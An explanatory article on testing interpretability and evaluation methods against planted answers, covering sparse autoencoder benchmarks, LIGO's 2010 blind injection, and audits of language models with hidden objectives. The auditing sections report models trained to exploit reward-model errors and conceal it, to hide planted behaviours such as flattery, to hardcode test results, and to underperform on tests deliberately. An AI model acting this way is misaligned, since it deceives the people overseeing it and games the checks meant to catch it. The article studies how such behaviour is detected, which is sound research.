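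When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit of 20, because the limit allows fewer other ways of rebuilding the activations.

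A rough calculation shows how a large set of wrong directions can still reconstruct activations well. Among 3,200 random directions chosen independently of the true ones, the closest to any given activation will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so account for 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. If each direction used removed a tenth of the squared length that remained, 20 directions would account for 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

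In a second version, some directions were far more common than others, as researchers believe they are in language models. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

These rates give rare and common directions equal weight, which makes the result look worse for typical activations. Based on the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. TopK may therefore have missed little of what was happening in a typical activation. A researcher looking for something rare would still be likely to miss it.

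### Autoencoders with random parts

For real language models there is no list of true directions to compare with, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores with autoencoders in which one part was random and could not learn, or could hardly learn:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps the random rule that decides how strongly each latent responds, and the decoder and the thresholds learn.
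- A soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using 73,728 latents with about 160 active at a time. If the usual scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned the right directions, the ordinary ones should score much higher.

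In the interpretability test, one copy of a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a latent and writes a description. A second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. The ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best random version 0.87. In the probing test, a classifier tries to recognise a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single latent. In the editing test, the researchers swap latents so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK.

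| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random versions of the autoencoder match the trained one, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different random versions. The frozen decoder, the random version that does best at probing, is far behind at editing. Across two designs, three layers and five random versions, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

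Most of the near-ties involve the soft-frozen decoder, which was significantly worse in only two of its six probing comparisons and none of its six editing comparisons. The versions with a fully frozen part were significantly worse in 19 of 24 probing comparisons and 20 of 24 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues treat the soft-frozen directions as practically random. They calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given true one is below 10⁻³¹⁵. However, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the similarity of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal.

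A stricter limit partly addresses this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction's similarity to an unrelated one can be at most 0.31. Variance explained fell to 0.69 under this limit, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

Some of the other ties in editing are weak evidence about either kind of autoencoder, because the trained ones barely worked. The editing score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the random versions 0.49–0.51. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored 0.53 and the random versions 0.48–0.52.

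The interpretability result is harder to dismiss, because researchers often present readable latents as evidence that an autoencoder has found something real. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7, and one responded to words for kindness and other good qualities in people. The activations all came from a trained language model, which already groups related texts together, so a random direction can pick out a recognisable group. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable latents even in language models with random weights.

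### A larger set of planted features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a more elaborate design than three thousand independent directions. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature in a hierarchy can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. Other features tend to appear together, and some are much more common than others. An activation contains 34 features on average.

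The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real language models also contain more features than any autoencoder can represent. They trained five designs at several levels of sparsity and used F1 to score each latent as a detector of its closest feature. F1 combines the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects with the share of the latent's activations that are correct, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

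The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Ordinary probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The information was therefore present and easy to read, but the autoencoders failed to separate it cleanly. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained with labels.

Another design, Matching Pursuit, explained the most variance but matched the planted features poorly. It picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the direction that best fits what is left of the activation, much as in the rough calculation above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other designs explained less variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but matched the planted features less well. Someone who looked only at reconstruction would have concluded that it handled the overlap best.

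Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on this benchmark. TopK again recovered the features best. Matryoshka came last, although it had done best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so a poor result on planted features may reflect the autoencoder's training as well as its design.

### Do the benchmark scores track true quality?

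Planted features can also test the indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data, created artificial versions of three SAEBench tests, and checked whether the autoencoders that scored best were also the ones whose directions best matched the planted directions.

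One of the three was the probing test. Another, targeted probe perturbation, trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then deletes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether the others still work. The third, spurious correlation removal, trains a probe on deliberately biased data in which, for instance, all the doctors are male. It then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

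The table gives rank correlations between score and true quality. A negative correlation means that better autoencoders tend to score worse. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in the probing test, and for 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents in the other tests.

| Test | Fewest latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, features too rare for the autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
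| Targeted probe perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The rare features are a negative control. The autoencoders lacked the capacity to learn them, so a valid test's scores on these features should be unrelated to autoencoder quality. Probing roughly meets this standard. Targeted probe perturbation does not, and its scores track quality better on the rare features than on those the autoencoders were expected to learn.

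Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by giving it the true directions and latents. This is a planted effect for the benchmark, since any valid score should rank it first. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders, even at the usual setting of 10 deleted latents. This is possibly because a perfect autoencoder has one latent for each feature, so if the test deletes ten, at least nine represent something other than the unwanted feature.

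On real activations from Gemma, scores on both failing tests fell during training when the tests deleted 500 latents. Taken literally, these scores would mean that training makes an autoencoder worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

With 16 latents, even the probing test could no longer distinguish good autoencoders from mediocre ones. Nearly all of them identified common features more than 99% of the time, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A newer version, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, produced the most reliable score in the study. But when Chanin trained four close variants of one design on Gemma, three times each, only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those 7 measured reconstruction.

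Chanin could not validate the interpretability and editing scores on planted features, because an artificial direction has no meaning in words and there is no language model to edit. The versions with random parts came closest to the trained autoencoder on those two scores. Probing is the score with some evidence of validity, and the trained autoencoder usually scored higher on it, but only slightly. The best random version in the table was 0.03 behind, and Chanin estimates that two single runs of the probing test with one latent must differ by 0.035 before the difference is reliable.

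### Networks built from a program

Circuit-finding methods are meant to identify the components of a network, and the connections between them, that produce a behaviour. To test such a method, a researcher needs a network whose algorithm is already known.

Tracr (2023) compiles a short program, for example one that counts how often each letter has occurred, into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. There is no training, so the researcher who wrote the program knows which component carries out each step. InterpBench (2024) instead trains some of a network's components to follow the steps of a known algorithm and keeps the remaining components from affecting the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network.

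Scoring works as it does for other planted effects. Suppose the network has 100 connections and the known algorithm uses 10 of them. A method that returns 12 connections, 8 of them correct, has a recovery rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 4 in 90, or 4.4%. If the method ranks all the connections instead of selecting a subset, the researcher can compute how often a used connection ranks above an unused one.

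Even when the algorithm is known, the correct circuit may depend on the question. Méloux and colleagues give an example with one input, *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets the other components to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the full network's when inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common.

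| Proposed circuit | Normal running | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the network runs normally, A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce its behaviour perfectly. A method that prefers small circuits would return A or B, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Either answer would miss half of the true wiring, although it is enough to produce the behaviour. Forcing each component to 1 in turn rules out A alone and B alone, leaving only the circuit that contains both.

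The researcher can see which components to force in a network this small, but in a large one, backup components may take over only under certain conditions. Méloux and colleagues regard finding the right interventions as an open problem. They also cite exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even when the network was random. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) used Tracr to test ways of estimating how much each component contributes to an output, and found that the measurements he needed depended on how he divided the network into components.

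### How easy the easy cases are

Compiled networks and artificial activations differ from those of trained models in ways that may matter. Tracr gives every step of a program its own place in the network, but a trained network need not be organized this way. Artificial activations are built on the assumption that every feature is a fixed direction, which some researchers doubt for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include.

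They reply that their benchmark is a minimum test. Autoencoders are meant to find features that are directions, so a design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that their artificial data reproduce several results from language models, such as Matryoshka autoencoders learning good latents despite poor reconstruction. This is some evidence that the data are realistic, but it is weaker than a successful prediction would be, because those results were already known when they built the benchmark.

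The reply works only if the artificial case is easier, which is doubtful for the 3,200 directions. Suppose an encoder is given every true direction and measures how strongly an activation points along each one. A direction that is present gives a reading of about 1. Each absent direction also gives a random reading, because it overlaps with the 20 active directions, and these readings have a standard deviation of about √(20/100), or 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent directions would then read above 1, twice the number present. In SynthSAEBench, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of √(34/768), or 0.21, and hardly any absent feature would read above 1. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, but by this measure their setting is harder than SynthSAEBench.

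TopK's 99.9% shows that the directions could be recovered, even though the other designs failed to do so. But this success did not carry over to real activations, where TopK autoencoders with random parts stayed close to the fully trained one, as with the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's near-perfect score to the simplicity of the artificial data.

The verdict on a benchmark can also depend on the artificial data. When Chanin varied the structure of the planted features within reasonable limits, the correlation between scores on the spurious correlation removal test and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who had tried only the most favourable version would have called the test excellent. The test's low ranking of the perfect autoencoder is a stronger reason to distrust it, because one counterexample is enough. So is the decline in its scores during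 training on Gemma, because Gemma is a real language model.

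## Hiding the planted answer from the investigators

The researchers who planted 3,200 directions in artificial activations knew the right answer when they ran their tests. A researcher who knows the answer can easily keep adjusting an analysis until it produces that answer. Suppose a pipeline finds a planted effect 30% of the time, and each change of settings gives an independent 30% chance. A researcher who stops at the first success will find the effect within five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). She would then report that the pipeline passed, even though it misses most real effects.

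In a blind test, the investigators do not know whether the data contain a planted effect, or what it is. They cannot tune their analysis towards a known answer, and they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, so the test checks their judgement as well as their code.

### A secret signal in September 2010

In autumn 2009, LIGO and Virgo, a partner detector near Pisa, agreed to let a team of about five people fake gravitational waves. Two LIGO physicists, Kanner and Weinstein, describe this in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. Even many senior managers did not know the team's plans. The team could add no signals, one or several. It recorded the details in a sealed envelope and left evidence in data channels that everyone else promised not to open. It made the fake signal by moving the detectors' mirrors with magnets, whereas LIGO's later hardware injections moved them with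 a laser.

On 16 September 2010, a program scanning incoming data flagged a loud signal within about a minute. The alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. His plots showed a chirp, the rising tone that physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for half an hour, judged it valid and sent its estimated position to robotic telescopes. According to LIGO's account, four ground-based telescope projects and the Swift satellite took images, but preliminary results showed no afterglow.

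The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a signal. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how they made null data from the real recordings. A gravitational wave crosses from one LIGO site to the other in at most 10 milliseconds. If the analysts shift one site's data by 5 seconds, any signal that appears at both sites must be a coincidence. They tried every multiple of 5 seconds on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. That noise contained five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate, or one in 40,000 years. The search had six categories in which a false alarm could have occurred, so they multiplied the rate by six and reported one false alarm in about 7,000 years.

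All five coincidences in these null data paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with a chance burst of noise at Livingston, and without the candidate there were none. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, calls such pairs "little dogs". Removing them assumes the candidate is real, but keeping them counts a probable signal as noise. He sees no right answer and suggests calculating the rate both ways. The 7,000-year figure includes the pairs, which makes it the more cautious of the two.

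The collaborations also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors, and found no source on Earth for the signal. A loud burst of noise occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the merger, but the signal was in the detectors' sensitive range for less than four seconds. Abadie and colleagues therefore found no sign that an instrumental fault had corrupted it. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) later reported irregular noise at Livingston before and during the signal, which made the estimates from that detector alone less precise.

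After six months of work, about 700 scientists agreed on a paper that claimed "evidence" for a direct detection. A separate committee reviewed the analysis, and on 14 March 2011 the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. They had already opened the champagne when Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, opened the envelope and told them the signal was fake.

Kanner and Weinstein believe that the possibility of a fake restrained both those who wanted to dismiss the event and those who wanted to promote it. But when people suspect that a signal was planted, their response is an imperfect test of how they would treat a real one. In his slides, Weinstein describes the temptation to assume that the signal was fake and get some sleep.

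### When the answer key has a bug

The collaborations had found the signal but drawn some wrong conclusions about its source. The table combines LIGO's account, Abadie and colleagues' paper, Fairhurst's slides (*The Big Dog “GW event”!*) and the 2013 study.

| Property | Conclusion before the envelope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 06:42:23 UTC | Right |
| Chirp mass | 4.4 to 5.2 times the Sun's mass | Consistent with the planted value |
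| Ratio of the two masses | Between 1 and 4 | Significantly biased |
| Type of merger | Two black holes | Wrong: a black hole and a neutron star |
| Spin | The heavier object spins fast | Right |
| Position in the sky | Towards the constellation Canis Major | Wrong, according to LIGO |

The chirp mass sets how quickly the tone rises. For masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ it is

(*m*₁*m*₂)^(3/5) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)^(1/5)

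Very different pairs of objects can have the same chirp mass. For example, two black holes of 5.4 solar masses each have a chirp mass of 4.7 solar masses, and so do a neutron star of 2 solar masses and a black hole of 18. An analysis can therefore get the chirp mass right and still misidentify the objects.

Within hours, the collaborations traced the errors to the software that had made the fake signal. It used an outdated formula for the waveform, and it had the wrong sign for one detector, which moved the apparent source to another part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for both bugs, they easily recovered the intended values. According to the review *Gravitational Waves* (2012), the data had contained a clue, because the signal fitted a less advanced formula better than the best one available, and there is no reason to expect that of a real wave.

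The accounts differ on how badly the analysis did. LIGO says the planted source was nowhere near Canis Major, but Abadie and colleagues say its position was consistent with the combined ranges from several waveform models, perhaps only because those ranges were wide. The 2013 study also blames the wrong masses partly on the analysts, who had not used the same version of the formula as the planted signal.

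Blinding was valuable here because the answer key was wrong. If the analysts had known the intended position, they might have changed correct code until it reproduced the sign error. Instead, they reported what they found in the data, and the mismatch with the answer key exposed the bug.

The exercise was almost worthless as a measure of the recovery rate, because one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that misses 95% of signals. Earlier exercises add little evidence. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports two previous blind injections, one of which imitated a merger. A data-quality rule rejected that candidate because of seismic noise at Livingston. The analysts later wrote that they would probably have overruled the rejection, but they already knew the answer when they wrote this.

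The main benefits were in the parts of the pipeline that nobody had tested together. The collaborations agreed for the first time on what evidence a detection required. *Big Dig* (2013), a post by a co-chair of the review, describes the event as the first realistic test of the programs that estimate a source's properties. The test led the group to build a single shared library for those programs.

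### Why LIGO planned no more

Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO made no blind injections in the first run of its upgraded detectors and planned none for later runs. They don't explain why there, but the history suggests some reasons.

LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave on 14 September 2015, during a test period for which it had not convened an injection team. Many members still suspected a fake. They looked in the secret data channel, found it empty, and checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled former employee had planted the signal. According to Nautilus, an injection team might have been active and sworn to secrecy if the wave had come a few days later, so LIGO apparently still had the option of planting signals in secret.

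The 2010 exercise helped in 2015 because the collaboration could reuse its checklist and committee. But LIGO had less need for practice once it had real signals, and the 2012 review describes the time and effort spent on the fake one as extreme. Another secret signal would also have led astronomers to point their telescopes at an event that never happened, because they have to react before the light from a merger fades.

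LIGO kept another form of blinding, in which analysts fix their methods on time-shifted data and software injections before they look at the real coincidences. Fixing the rules in advance can also cause trouble. In 2003, a search done this way produced one candidate, which turned out to be the sound of a propeller plane over Hanford. The analysts had no rule for aircraft because private planes may not fly there, but the pilot was lost. Weinstein recalls a "religious war" over whether to exclude the event, even though the plane was clearly audible in the microphone recordings.

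### Four teams and one hidden objective

Researchers who audit language models for hidden objectives have few natural cases to practise on, much like LIGO before 2015, so Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model (the program that scores a language model's answers during training) and not to admit doing so.

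Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days without knowing its objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

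This result suggests that access matters, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team without access would still have a one in four chance of being that team. The teams also differed in skill and methods. The training data included the documents that Marks and colleagues had used to plant the objective, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find. A second game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), also suggests that access matters, because conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

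Games with human teams are hard to scale up because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. An AI investigator can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator to compare auditing tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company.

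For each behaviour, some models learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown it. Others learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Every model then received either weaker or stronger training not to admit the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two strengths of this training gave 56 models.

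The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of words), it had to name ten possible behaviours. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each model and tool.

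| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues a text outside the chat format | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling (the model writes the user's next message), with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (the investigator writes the start of the model's answer), with a helper | 51.6% |
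| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models, but these amount to far fewer than 896 independent trials. The results seem to vary mostly between behaviours, and there are only 14 of those. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs on one of the models with that behaviour.

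The scoring is also generous because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An investigator that never spoke to any model and always gave the same ten guesses would score 71% if all ten were on the list of 14. Claude did not have the list, but flattery and self-promotion are easy to guess. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and the investigator was told to find it, so the success rates don't measure the false positive rate. LIGO's team, by contrast, had the option of planting nothing. A comparable control here would be to run the investigator on the original Llama, which has no planted behaviour, and count how often it names one of the 14.

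### Tools that found evidence but did not help

Before the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. The transcripts show three reasons.

First, the investigator often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, it never called it. When it used prefilling, it tended to supply opening words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The helper model solved this problem by generating varied inputs automatically.

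Second, some tools misled Claude. When it read summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

Third, investigators can misinterpret the evidence their tools give them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model grew increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

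Interpretability tools helped in some cases. On the model that opposed AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16 by pointing the investigator towards AI policy. But text completion with a helper produced 15 successful runs on the same model.

That model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. The investigator was not told the planted behaviours, but the people who tuned its tools knew them for these 12 models, and the overall averages appear to include all 12. This tuning probably does not explain the main result, since text completion with a helper also succeeded in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models with the stronger concealment training, none of which were among the 12.

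### A planted decision tree

If a model would state its hidden rule when asked in the right way, a tool that recovers the rule may only have gotten the model to state it, so the tool's success does not show that it read anything from the activations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a test that controls for it.

They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a random decision tree that used one to four of the ten fields. A model with a three-field tree might say yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanations.

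The investigator saw ten random decisions and, in most versions, one tool's output for the same ten cases. One language model inferred a rule from these, and another applied the rule to 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage of new cases in which the rule agreed with the model, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
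|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the investigator knows the rule is a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, only the gradient and relevance patching, a related method that scores each field's effect on the decision, reliably beat having the ten decisions alone. Zhong and colleagues found a likely reason in the scores each tool gave the fields. Whether a field was part of the planted rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but at most about 2% for the other tools they analysed. The scores of the logit lens,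 which translates activations into words, depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

The last row of the table comes from an ordinary program that took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten decisions, without looking inside the model. When explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Anyone who knows what kind of rule to expect could therefore get much of the improvement over the first row without the tool. In a real audit, nobody would know what kind of rule to expect, so the tool would still be useful.

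Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanations, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an ideal investigator, adding *W* raises the accuracy by at most

√(*I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) / 2)

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already provide. If a model has fully explained its rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the result.

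Accuracy fell steeply as the rules used more fields. With one field, most methods were right more than 94% of the time. With four, all methods scored between 57% and 61%, and guessing would score about 50%. A four-field tree has 16 branches, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. Relevance patching still identified the relevant fields much better than the ten decisions alone did, but it could not supply the missing thresholds.

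The team then let an AI agent try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours. The agent tested 78 versions on the car-buying models, whose rules were available for scoring, so it could tune towards the known answers. The best version beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models and by 1.4 points on the other scenarios, which the agent had not used for tuning. Most of the gain therefore seems real, though both differences are within the margin of error.

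### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to all these tests is that a behaviour someone trains into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations of models finetuned on one narrow subject with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated text. When they added the average difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the finetuning data. An AI investigator with access to this difference identified the finetuning subject significantly better than investigators that could only question the model.

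Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to their narrow training data, because mixing ordinary text into it largely removed the trace. Their method also needs a copy of the model from just before the extra training. Such a copy may not exist for a behaviour that developed gradually along with thousands of others.

*AuditBench* provides further evidence of this, because its document-trained models were much easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. On demonstration-trained models with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Text completion may work so well on the document-trained models because it has them continue a document, which is how they learned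 the behaviour. If so, the tool is detecting the planting method as much as the behaviour.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *AuditBench* and *Pando* used existing sparse autoencoders trained on the original models, so these could not have learned features that appeared only with the planted behaviour. A natural behaviour would already be present when someone trained an autoencoder on the finished model. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on their simple rules are unlikely to succeed in a real audit, but this is not necessarily true of sparse autoencoders.

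Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by varying the planting method and reporting the results separately. For text completion with a helper, the success rate was 86.6% on document-trained models with weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with stronger concealment training. Each combination of planting method and concealment training accounts for a quarter of the 56 models, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on demonstration-trained models. Nobody knows which planting method produces models more like one with a natural hidden behaviour, so an auditor planning to rely on this tool should expect a success rate nearer 31% until there is evidence for the higher one.

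## Testing evaluation software with runs whose score is known

*AuditBench* measured success rates by using a language model to judge whether each guess matched the planted behaviour. If that judge had accepted vague guesses, every tool would have looked better than it was. Every language model evaluation uses some procedure to turn behaviour into a score, and researchers can test that procedure on runs whose correct score they already know.

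An evaluation has four parts. The task sets a problem and a starting state, such as a database or a folder of code. The agent, a language model plus the code that lets it use tools, tries to solve the problem. The scorer decides whether it succeeded, and the statistics turn many such verdicts into a success rate or a comparison. Each part has its own known-answer run:

| Part | Known-answer run | Correct result |
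|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out a reference solution | Pass |
| Agent | Use an agent that does nothing | Fail |
| Scorer | Grade transcripts that people have labelled | Same verdicts as the labels |
| Statistics | Compare two runs of the same system | Usually no significant difference |

### An agent that beat GPT-4o by doing nothing

*Anchor* (2026) reports that the first two checks passed on all 300 tasks in business software. On each task, a script that carried out the reference plan got full marks, and a run without any agent got zero.

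Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests agents on customer requests to an airline and a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The correct response to these requests leaves the database unchanged, so the scorer passes any agent that makes no changes. An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

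*Veritas* (2026), a study of programs that verify agents' work, describes the same fault in more detail. In 24 airline tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database. For 23 of them, the scorer also doesn't require the agent to give the customer any particular information, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. A scorer can't distinguish a justified refusal from inactivity unless it checks what the agent told the customer.

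A task that works at release can also break later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the measured success rate of a leading open-source agent on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation would probably have exposed the problem.

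### Wrong solutions that are nearly right

Rejecting an empty answer is easy, so tests of a scorer also need to include plausible wrong ones. *Veritas* tested each scorer with near-misses, solutions with a small fault. On 89 tasks, the scorer accepted the reference solution and two equivalent ones, and rejected the empty run and every near-miss. On 33 others, it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss. Testing with only the empty run would have missed the faulty scorers on those 33 tasks.

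*GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for video games, includes only tasks whose scoring software gives the right result on solutions with known outcomes. A correct solution must pass, as must a second one that behaves identically but is written differently. A solution with common errors must fail, as must versions of the correct solution that each lack one required capability. The developers relax, tighten or discard any task that does not meet these conditions. From about 200 ideas, they produced 122 tasks that completed these checks and a review by an AI agent. Human reviewers admitted 72 of them.

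Each near-miss also needs checking to confirm that it should fail. *Veritas* made some near-misses by cutting parts from reference scripts, but some cuts removed only printed output, an internal check or nothing, so a scorer would be correct to pass those scripts.

### A script that nearly tied with the best models

A do-nothing agent shows whether points are available without any work, but even when work is required, the surrounding code may do it instead of the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Its agents have to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

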